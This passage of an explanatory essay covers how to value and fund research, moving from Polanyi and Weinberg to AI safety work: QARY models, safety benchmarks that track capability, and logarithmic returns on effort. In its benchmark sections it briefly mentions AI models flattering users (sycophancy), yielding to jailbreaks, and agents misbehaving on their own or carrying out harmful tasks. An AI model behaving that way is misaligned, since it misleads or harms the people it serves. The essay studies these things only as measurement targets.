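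In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, proposed that the minimum standard for acceptable work should be the same in every field. If journals accept weaker papers in astronomy than in medicine, he argued, too much effort is going into astronomy, and funders should move money to fields where it would produce better work. He judged work by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject. He thought physics could score as highly as biology because its accuracy and theoretical scope make up for inanimate matter being less interesting than living things.

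Nobody understands both astronomy and medicine well enough to compare them. Polanyi argued that each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and that a chain of these overlapping judgements connects the most distant fields. In a footnote, he suggested that governments could use similar chains to compare departments whose purposes "cannot be valued in terms of money".

The proposal is attractive because it needs no common unit, but it can only correct the balance between fields. Standards could be equal across fields even if the total amount of research were half or double what it should be. Scientific merit is also different from usefulness. Polanyi accepted this, and thought it impossible to steer science towards public benefit. In January 1945, someone asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell on a BBC programme about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think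 of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that such surprises were the exception. Weinberg (1964), in *Criteria for scientific choice*, an article first published in 1963, wanted to judge a field partly from outside. As Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* summarises the proposal, the internal criteria are whether a field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are its value to technology, to society and to neighbouring sciences. Weinberg thought the external ones mattered more, and he graded five fields to show how the criteria would work. *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a set of reading notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his assessments at length:

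| Field | Readiness and people | Value to other sciences | Value to technology and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest grades | A+ | Very high |
| High-energy physics | Plenty to do, and the best people | Poor | Almost none |
| Nuclear energy | Ready, with good people | Wide | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Good people, unsure how to attack the main problems | Strong links with one another | High |
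| Manned space flight | Competent people, but unknown risks to astronauts | Low | Low |

Weinberg said that the low grades for high-energy physics would not bother him if the field were cheap. His argument was about opportunity cost, since the field employed brilliant people who could have done more good elsewhere.

The physicist Victor Weisskopf, of the CERN laboratory, answered Weinberg in *Two open letters*. He accepted all three external criteria, and even Weinberg's definition of value to other sciences, but rejected his verdict on high-energy physics. Agreeing on the criteria did not settle the dispute because the two men still had to judge how much high-energy physics contributed to the rest of science, and Weisskopf came from one of the field's leading laboratories.

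In a second article, Weinberg separated practical research from science for its own sake. He thought the money for practical research should come from the budget for the purpose it serves. For example, if $200 million a year were available to slow population growth in India, research on better contraceptives should compete for money with the distribution of existing ones, not with work on the genetic code. He expected only basic science to need a general science budget.

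Johnson's 1965 chapter approached the same problem from an economist's perspective. A committee of the US House of Representatives had asked the National Academy of Sciences how much the government should spend on basic research and how to divide the money. Johnson's rule was to fund each field until the last dollar brought the same social return in all of them, and to set the total so that this return matched the return on other investments. He conceded at once that nobody had the information needed to apply it, and that the rule could serve "at best as a way of formulating decisions".

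Johnson was more critical of the rules of thumb that people used instead. One was to spend a fixed percentage of national income on basic research. This assumes that spending was right in whatever year the percentage came from, and that the right percentage never changes. Another was to support every competent scientist. This treats the current number of scientists as correct, even though better pay and careers attract more of them. Johnson noticed that rules like these led either to the present level of support or to an increase. He thought Congress should weigh science against other public needs, and not leave the decision to scientists or any other group that would benefit.

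His list of missing facts is still relevant. He wanted to know how fast returns diminish, whether more money would buy more research or mostly raise salaries, whether public money would replace private money, and whether someone else would do the work anyway. A funder needs all of these answers to estimate Δp.

### What carries over to AI safety

The argument about spillovers applies to safety research with little change, since a published safety method is close to a public good. But there is no reason to expect the social return to be two to four times the private return, as it was for ordinary R&D. The ratio was ten to one in the earlier example of a company that would bear a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and it may be close to one to one for work that mainly makes a product more pleasant to use.

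The reasons for too much research also apply to AI safety. Several companies may develop the same safety test in secret, and a company may pay for research that wins customers from a rival without reducing anyone's risk. These possibilities make Nelson's argument less convincing here. The fact that AI companies do safety research at their own expense shows that the last project is worth more to society than it costs, and that donors should pay for more, only if the company's benefit is also a benefit to society and the research donors would fund resembles the research companies do. A project that makes a chatbot more popular might be worth its cost to the company but do nothing to reduce serious harm.

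Weinberg's point about budgets is useful because safety research has a practical purpose and competes with other ways of making AI less dangerous, such as inspections, tighter security or slower development. A government with $1 billion to reduce AI risk may do better to enforce existing rules than to look for new methods. Polanyi's equal standards are less useful because an elegant proof about a kind of AI system that nobody builds could have great scientific merit without preventing any harm.

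The published estimates mostly do not apply to safety research, because they rely on measures that it may leave unchanged. If the research prevents a disaster, output continues as before, and no statistic shows the loss avoided. Griliches's hospitals, by contrast, had patients to count before the vaccine. Patents are a poor guide because researchers publish many safety methods without patenting them, and a patent shows that a method is new but is little evidence of how much risk it removes. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so prices leave out most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

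Economists can measure the value of research better when the harm it aims to prevent happens often. In *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, Garber and Romer found the same general case for public support in medicine, where much of the benefit is avoided illness. Medical researchers can count deaths before and after a new treatment and compare patients who receive it with those who don't.

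The oceanographer Roger Revelle made a similar estimate for weather research in the National Academy's report. Floods had cost the United States about $280 million a year from 1946 to 1960. He thought better long-range forecasts might prevent 25% to 50% of this damage, so they would be worth $70 million to $140 million a year. The same method could work for safety research on AI fraud or on faults in medical software, if someone keeps good records of the losses.

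Revelle wrote that it was "extremely difficult to assign a dollar value to military effectiveness". Economists have no record of yearly losses from which to estimate the value of research that helps to prevent a war, or of research that might prevent an AI catastrophe. They have to base their estimates on judgements about the research, the risk it might remove and the value of removing that risk.

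## Proxies for the worth of a piece of safety research

People who compare safety projects rarely know how much risk each one removes, so they use proxies, measurable stand-ins for its value. They look at how often others cite a paper, what experts think of it, how much it raises a test score or whether companies use it. For programmes that recruit or train researchers, they can estimate how many years of good research each one adds.

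### Citations and expert opinion

A citation count is the number of later papers that refer to a paper. Citation habits differ between fields, so analysts often divide the count by the average for papers of the same age and field. A paper with 40 citations where the average is 10 scores 4.

A paper's citation count measures how many authors noticed or used it. Researchers who run a test cite the paper that introduced it, even if the test is poor, and those who correct a famous mistake cite the paper that contains it. Research that a company keeps secret gets no citations. Counts also rise with the size of the field. If the roughly 600 technical safety researchers of 2025 became 1,200, with the same citation habits, older papers would be cited about twice as often without becoming any more useful.

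Experts can recognise a mistake, or the importance of an unpublished result, but their opinions may rest on one another's. *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) contrasts "direct evaluation", where research is good because it works, with "eigen-evaluation", where researchers vouch for one another. The term "eigen-evaluation" comes from the mathematics behind Google's early ranking of web pages, in which a page ranked highly if highly ranked pages linked to it. Ruby thinks only eigen-evaluation applies to research on aligning superintelligent systems, since there is no such system to try the research on. Researchers can often evaluate work on present systems directly, for example by attacking a filter to see whether it holds.

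Reputation can also decide what counts as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing*, a study led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that work by safety teams and famous safety researchers is often called safety research by default. They think some of it would be considered ordinary capability research if other people had written it.

### Comparing works in pairs

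A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show whether a 4 is worth twice as much as a 2 or a thousand times as much. Asking for ratios avoids this problem. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) asked six researchers from the effective altruism community to compare 15 works, not all of them about AI. The works ranged from a forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. Each person spent an hour or two using an app that showed two works at a time, and entered how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app chose the pairs so that nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

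The six ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much the works differed in value. Fin Moorhouse's answers made the best work about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst, while Gavin Leech's made it about 4 trillion times as valuable. Leech argued in the comments that such numbers are easy to reach. He wrote that the book *Superintelligence* has 100,000 times as many readers as a stub on a wiki, concerns an issue 1,000 times as important and makes 1,000 times as many new points, which multiply to a factor of 100 billion.

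People also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged work M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. Those judgments make M 400 times as valuable as J, but Yagudin's direct comparison of the two gave 33 times. Leech took particular care to be consistent, yet one of his ratios was 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons it was calculated from.

NunoSempere reconciled such answers by averaging the different routes, which for 400 and 33 gives about 115. A commenter suggested placing all the works on a logarithmic scale so that the distances fit the stated gaps as closely as possible, which gives about 62 using only Yagudin's four answers. The post *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* offers a more principled way to estimate the values and to measure each person's consistency. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics*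 traces the idea of asking for ratios to Thurstone in 1927. But no formula can show whether 33 or 400 was nearer the truth.

In a follow-up later in 2022, six participants estimated the value of nine grants that Coefficient Giving had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. They compared the grants in pairs with the app. They also sorted the grants into groups and compared each group with a reference, such as a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A participant's two 90% ranges for the same grant, one from each method, often did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, different participants' ranges mostly overlapped. They may have learned facts from each other or deferred to whoever sounded most confident. The organiser treated the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy.

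Linch Zhang, who took part in the first experiment, had a more basic objection. Zhang had little intuition about what difference a piece of research had made without long thought, because most of the effect depends on a few specific events, such as whether a report changed one funder's decision. Participants had an hour or two to assess 15 works, which was too little time to find out whether such events had happened. The organiser came to favour quick comparisons for small decisions and, for large ones, an explicit model of how a project is supposed to help.

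### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness models for programmes that bring people into the field. Their unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making systems hard to trick). Other work counts for more or less:

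| Adjustment | Counts as 1 | Other values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10; engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average in machine learning | 10 for a hand-picked scientist |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden triggers for bad behaviour); 100 for stopping AI systems from seeking power |
| Productivity | Career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
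| Timing | Research now | 0.8 in one year; 0.17 in eight years |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | Lower as the chance of leaving rises |

For each participant, the models multiply these numbers and add up the result over 60 years:

**QARYs = S × A × ∫ (h × R × P × D × L) dt**

S is the type of researcher and A is ability. The integral runs from year 0 to year 60. Inside it, h is the share of a full working year spent on research, R is relevance, P is productivity, D is the time discount and L is the probability of still working in AI. The modellers calculated this total with and without the programme, and counted only the difference as the benefit.

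Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who, after two years, works on robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Before discounting, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten add 11.6, or 58 per $1 million. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, those 58 years are worth only about 3 years of research today, and the programme yields about 3 QARYs per $1 million.

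Subtracting what would have happened anyway matters just as much for programmes aimed at working researchers. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at a major machine-learning conference, the modellers assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would do research with an average relevance of 5.05 without the contest and 5.15 after it. The contest gets lasting credit for the difference of 0.1, which is about a fiftieth of what it would get without the subtraction.

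The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a 10-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Hand-picked PhD student on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
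| Hand-picked scientist on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

### Why a party beat a fellowship by six thousand times

By these figures, a dollar spent on the NeurIPS social bought about 6,000 times as much research as a dollar spent on the Atlas Fellowship. The modellers added their assumptions in stages, which makes it possible to see where the gap came from:

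| After adjusting for | Atlas, QARYs per $1 million | Social, QARYs per $1 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 34,000 | 2,300 |
| Type of researcher | 39 | 77,000 | 2,000 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 394,000 | 1,200 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and timing | 4.7 | 29,000 | 6,200 |

Most of the gap comes from the cost per participant. The Atlas figures imply roughly 110 students at about $80,000 each, while the conference social cost about $15 per person. Adjusting for relevance favoured Atlas, because the modellers expected it to change its participants' later choice of topic much more than the social would. The last stage widened the gap about fivefold, because high-school students start research many years later than the professors and scientists at a conference, and a 20% discount severely reduces the value of late research.

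Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted several of the inputs. One who checked the code found an assumption that the social would make attendees' research about 25% more relevant, which seemed a lot for a single event. The benefit is proportional to this shift, so the social would still beat Atlas by about 600 times if the true shift were a tenth as large, but it would be worth nothing if it changed nobody's research. A funder also could not spend $9 million this way, because that would pay for about 1,700 socials and the same people would keep turning up.

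Another reader asked where the weights for researchers' ability and type came from, and which rested on evidence. The modellers had surveyed practitioners and added their own staff's judgement, and called their assumptions "first-pass guesses". The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the figures, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were unsure. The weights for relevance matter most because, by the modellers' own account, switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's result a thousandfold.

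The discount rate is also open to dispute. The modellers argued that early researchers shape a young field, so a year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks safety work will become more useful as AI systems improve could argue the reverse. If research gains 20% in value each year, a year of work now is worth less than three months of work done eight years from now. The student group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

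The Center said in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate its programmes. A reader later asked whether the models had led it to change its portfolio and whether it still used the method, but got no reply in the thread. Someone outside the Center estimated the value of AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and converted the result to 333 QARYs per $1 million. The estimate fell to about 75 after another reader pointed out the 20% discount and the low weight for engineers.

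### Safety benchmarks that mostly track capability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Unlike expert opinion, it gives a result that anyone can check. But if a more capable model scores higher on a safety benchmark without any safety work, the gain is weak evidence of the worth of safety research.

Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens. They first combined the results of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary capability tests into one capability score, chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured about 70%. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. In every row below, a higher score means a safer model:

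| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
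| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top four rows correlate with capability at least as strongly as capability tests do with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present capability gains as safety progress, whether or not they mean to mislead.

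The choice of formula alone can determine how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 80% is less well calibrated but scores 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score almost duplicated accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

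A high correlation suggests that the property will improve anyway as companies build more capable models, so safety research on it adds little, even if the property is valuable, as truthfulness is. Suppose a company's old model scores 60 on a truthfulness test and its new one scores 80. If models as capable as the new one usually score 78, safety work explains about 2 of the 20 points. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse as models improve.

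### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. Two benchmarks were more likely to produce similar rankings if they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than if they were meant to measure the same concept. The results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

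In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet companies often report it as their only result on bias.

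*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and classifies each as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

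Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02.

Studies of AI agents conflict on whether more capable models are safer. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, more capable models were generally safer, though the figures leave out tasks the agent failed to carry out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports early signs from several other benchmarks that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. Both findings can be true, because following instructions well and resisting an attacker are different skills.

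Even a sound benchmark does not measure harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. As a partial remedy, they suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of harmful request by how common that type is. By their figures, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual content, but sexual requests were over a hundred times as common. The formula therefore gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries and about 900 unrefused sexual ones. (Their table has a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match the inputs.) The formula still leaves out how bad each failure is.

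### Use in real products

Adoption is one possible proxy for a safety method's worth, since a method has to be used to protect anyone. An analyst can count the companies that use a method, or the customers whose products include it. But companies disclose little about their safeguards and often adopt them for commercial reasons. For instance, wide use of training on people's ratings may mostly show that customers like the result.

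The number of users is also a poor measure of the size of the effect. Suppose a filter in a product with 500 million users prevents ten serious injuries a year, while a test that one company runs once leads it to cancel a system that would have injured a thousand people. Counting users would rank the filter far above the test. It would also give full credit to a method that someone else would have invented a month later.

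### When a proxy becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The related Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Yu and colleagues think fixed safety metrics are prone to both problems.

A proxy can mislead funders even if everyone is honest. Suppose the true values of a group of projects average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the proxy adds random errors that average zero and have the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, a project that scores 130 has an expected value of only 115. A funder who picks the highest scores is partly picking projects whose errors raised their scores, and the stricter the selection, the further the chosen projects fall short of their scores on average.

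A proxy becomes less reliable when people are rewarded for improving it. Someone rewarded for a benchmark score will look for the easiest way to raise it, and if the score tracks capability, that may be to train a larger model. Ren and colleagues describe this happening in research on robustness to corrupted images and other damaged inputs, where early researchers proposed measures that controlled for general capability but later work drifted towards measures that did not. They also blame public relations and grant applications, since both give researchers a reason to describe capability work as safety work. They argue that asking people to use a benchmark properly has not helped much, and that it is better to build the control for capability into the measure, as with calibration error.

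Quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) are just as easy to exploit. If a funder paid for each QARY, organisers would have an incentive to hold cheap events full of professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists, and to claim that the events had changed their research. The claim would be hard to disprove, because nobody sees what the professors would have done otherwise.

### Ranking projects and setting a total

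Most of these proxies can help rank similar projects. Citations can sort papers on one topic from the same year, and a benchmark can compare two safety methods on the same model if there is separate evidence that it measures the right thing. Adoption can help a funder choose between two similar filters. Only expert judgement, pairwise comparisons and QARYs can rank projects of different kinds, and those rankings depend heavily on whom the funder asks or which weights the modeller picks. The rankings are more useful for spotting a very poor purchase than for choosing between two good ones. For example, a funder can ask why a programme costs $80,000 per student without trusting the factor of 6,000.

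None of the proxies is enough to determine how much safety research there should be. Pairwise comparisons give only ratios, which would be the same if every work on the list were worth a tenth as much. Benchmark scores have no assigned monetary value. QARYs come closest because they have a natural zero and a cost, but in the models the ten-thousandth QARY in any one year is worth as much as the first, so adding them up can never show that a field has enough research.

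To decide how much research to fund in total, a funder would need to know how much risk the next QARY removes. A QARY from the hand-picked scientist costs about $6,000. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth $500 billion, that QARY is worth buying if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1.2 in 100 million. If avoiding it is worth $5 billion, the threshold is 1.2 in a million. The models don't estimate the actual reduction. The modellers counted research years instead, partly because estimating the reduction would have required much stronger assumptions.

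## Estimating what more research would change

In the test V × Δp > C, Δp is how much the next unit of research lowers the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require rerunning history with a smaller research budget. People who estimate Δp start from a general argument about how effort solves hard problems, then adjust for what they know about AI safety.

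### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

Researchers usually do the easiest useful work first, so each extra $1 million tends to achieve less than the one before. An estimate of Δp depends on how quickly returns diminish.

In a series of essays for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an answer for people who know very little about a problem. He imagined a one-off problem, such as designing an economical fusion reactor, with a fixed but unknown difficulty D. Spending achieves nothing until total spending reaches D, and then the whole problem is solved. Someone who has no idea of the scale of D might think it as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion.

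If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that a total of z is enough is:

**P(solved by z) = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)**

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of z adds the same amount, ln 2 ÷ ln(y ÷ x), to the chance of success, so the returns are logarithmic. If researchers have spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds is ln 2 ÷ ln(y ÷ z).

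Suppose a field has spent $1 billion without success, and the difficulty could be anything up to $1 trillion. Seen from today, further spending has these effects:

| Total spending rises from | Extra cost | Added chance of a solution | Added chance per extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $2 billion | $1 billion | 10 points | 10 points |
| $2 billion to $4 billion | $2 billion | 10 points | 5 points |
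| $4 billion to $8 billion | $4 billion | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| $256 billion to $512 billion | $256 billion | 10 points | 0.04 points |

"Doubling the field" here means doubling everything it has ever spent. Doubling one year's budget has a much smaller effect. If the field spends $200 million a year, doubling this year's budget would raise its chance of success this year from 2.6% to 4.9%.

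Δp is the added chance of a solution multiplied by the amount of risk the solution would remove. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a solution would halve it, raising the chance of a solution by 10 percentage points lowers the risk by half a percentage point.

The guess about the upper limit has little effect on the estimate. The next doubling of spending has a 15% chance of solving the problem if a solution could take up to 100 times the spending so far, and still has a 5% chance if it could take up to a million times. Cotton-Barratt concluded that this part of the estimate rarely changes the answer by much more than a factor of ten. He allowed separately for the possibility that a problem is impossible or plainly out of reach for now, which can reduce the estimate to almost nothing.

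AI safety is a field with many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued that returns in such a field are roughly logarithmic too. Suppose the field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If researchers take the easiest first, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group does the same amount of good but costs ten times as much as the one before.

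This argument assumes that the problems vary enormously in difficulty, that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The last two assumptions may not hold in AI safety. A reliable way to control systems much smarter than people might be both the hardest result to achieve and worth more than everything else in the field. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the pattern can fail early in a field's development, and AI safety is young.

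### How far to trust the logarithm

The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes as its baseline a 10% chance of solving a problem with each doubling of resources. For a problem ten times harder than the baseline, even a thousand times the resources would give only about a 10% chance of success, and the post argues that people could do better than that on most problems that are solvable in theory. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times easier than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare. Most problems worth considering should therefore differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. As evidence for logarithmic returns, the post mentions that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

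A commenter on the post called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the problem's structure. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced and distributed one, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. By contrast, the returns on clearing rubbish from a yard barely diminish, since each extra truckload costs about the same to remove.

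The model also fails when nobody knows how to approach a problem. Physicists don't work on teleportation, for example, because they wouldn't know where to begin. Another commenter quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, as saying that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Anyone who agrees should expect the next doubling of direct work on that problem to achieve almost nothing. Fixing known faults in existing AI models is more like clearing rubbish, because researchers know what to do next.

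The logarithm is therefore most useful for checking extreme claims. Someone who says that doubling the field would solve alignment, or that a thousand times the effort would achieve nothing, needs specific evidence about the problem. But a hundredfold range is still wide enough to change whether a particular budget looks too large or too small.

### Research that has to arrive in time

Extra research often brings forward a solution that would have come anyway. Cotton-Barratt applied this idea to fusion, assuming $5 billion of research a year, benefits of $1,000 billion a year once it works, and a 50% chance of success by the time the total spent has grown a hundredfold. The benefit per extra dollar is 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22. The calculation assumes that other funders don't change how much they give, but they may follow a new funder into the field, or give less because someone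 else is paying.

Safety research differs from fusion research because it has a deadline. Developing fusion power a month early would provide an extra month of cheap electricity. Developing a safety method a month early prevents a catastrophe only if the method would otherwise have come too late. The benefit of safety research therefore depends on the total done before the dangerous system arrives.

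Suppose the field's total in the earlier example will grow from $1 billion to $10 billion by the deadline. An extra $1 million then raises the chance of a solution in time by about 1.4 in 100,000. Using today's total in the formula would give an answer ten times as large.

### What one career adds

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania posted a calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimates how much good one more safety researcher would do. Someone who graduates in May 2029 and expects AGI in 2033 has about 3.6 years to work before it arrives. The calculator counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year, and the third and fourth as 0.7, which gives about 1.7 quality-adjusted years. It adjusts only for productivity, while the Center for AI Safety also adjusts its research years for topic and timing.

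The calculator puts the whole field's effort at roughly 15,000 of these years. Only about 1,100 people worked in the field in 2025, so the total must include years of future work. The new researcher's share is about 0.011%.

The calculator then assumes that each doubling of the field's effort removes 5% of the risk that remains. An increase of 0.011% is a tiny fraction of a doubling and removes about 8 millionths of the risk. With a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, and credit for only 30% of the work because someone else might have done the job, the career lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1.8 in 100 million. Changing one input at a time gives:

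| Change to the inputs | Fall in the probability of catastrophe, per 100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Each doubling removes 3% of the risk instead of 5% | 1.1 |
| The risk is 25% instead of 0.75% | 61 |
| Nobody else would have done the work, so the researcher gets full credit | 6.1 |
| A replacement would have done 97% as much, so the researcher gets 3% | 0.18 |

The 0.75% figure was a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student left the calculator's figures in the post but now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

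There is also reason to be cautious about the post's headline result, that the career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. Lowering the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% should cut that figure by about 40%, but in the post it falls by about 80%, to $1 million.

The effect of each doubling is the weakest input. The student took it from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and found no measurements. The 30% for replaceability is also a personal judgement. As evidence, the student cited that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grew by 80% a year, while the number of safety researchers grew by 25%. This could mean that few applicants become productive researchers, which would make a good one hard to replace, or that jobs are scarce and many people are waiting to fill them.

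The effect of a hire also depends on what each candidate would do without the job. If the runner-up goes to another safety organisation, the field gains a researcher even though the first employer could easily have hired someone else. If the person who takes the job would otherwise have done useful safety work elsewhere, the field gains less.

### How safety research can raise the risk

These estimates assume that safety research reduces the risk at least a little, but it can also increase it, for example by helping companies build more capable systems. A method for teaching a system what people want makes it safer, but also more useful and easier to sell. One commenter on the career calculator thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding up its development.

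A small speedup in AI development can cancel a safety project's benefit. Suppose that the field will be spending $1 billion a year when the dangerous system arrives. If a $10 million safety project brings the system forward by four days, the field loses about $11 million of research that it would have done before the system arrived. If the project's research is no better than average, the project does more harm than good.

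Safety research can also make companies more willing to release a dangerous system. A company can't sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby. If researchers fix that fault but miss a rarer and much worse one, the company may release a system that it would otherwise have held back. The overall risk is:

**risk = probability of release × risk if released**

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being released and, if released, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 2%. A partial fix cuts the danger after release to 4% but raises the chance of release to 80%. The overall risk rises to 3.2%, although the system itself is less than half as dangerous. Companies may accept this risk because most of the loss would fall on other people. The problem is worst when safety is all or nothing, since a partial fix then encourages release while barely reducing the danger.

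This argument has good replies. If competition means that a company will release the system anyway, the probability of release is already close to 100%, so the same fix lowers the risk from 10% to 4%. The argument is weakest against research that finds new reasons to hold a system back, such as a test that reveals a hidden danger, because that research makes release less likely. And if a company would have fixed the obvious faults itself to sell the product, outside researchers who fix them first barely raise or lower the risk. The argument is strongest against research that removes the last visible reason for holding a system back.

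### Why doubt about the sign is worse

If research is certain to lower the risk but nobody knows by how much, a high enough V can still show that it is worth more than it costs. Suppose a $1 million project lowers the risk by somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, and V, the value of avoiding the catastrophe, is $500 trillion. The project is then worth between $5 million and $50 million, which exceeds its cost even at the low end.

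Now suppose that the project is equally likely to lower the risk by 1 in 10 million or to raise it by the same amount. Its average effect is zero, whether avoiding the catastrophe is worth $500 trillion or a thousand times more. Raising V or expanding the programme increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. If the chance of a good effect is a little over half, the project looks worthwhile, but a slightly lower estimate of that chance can reverse the conclusion.

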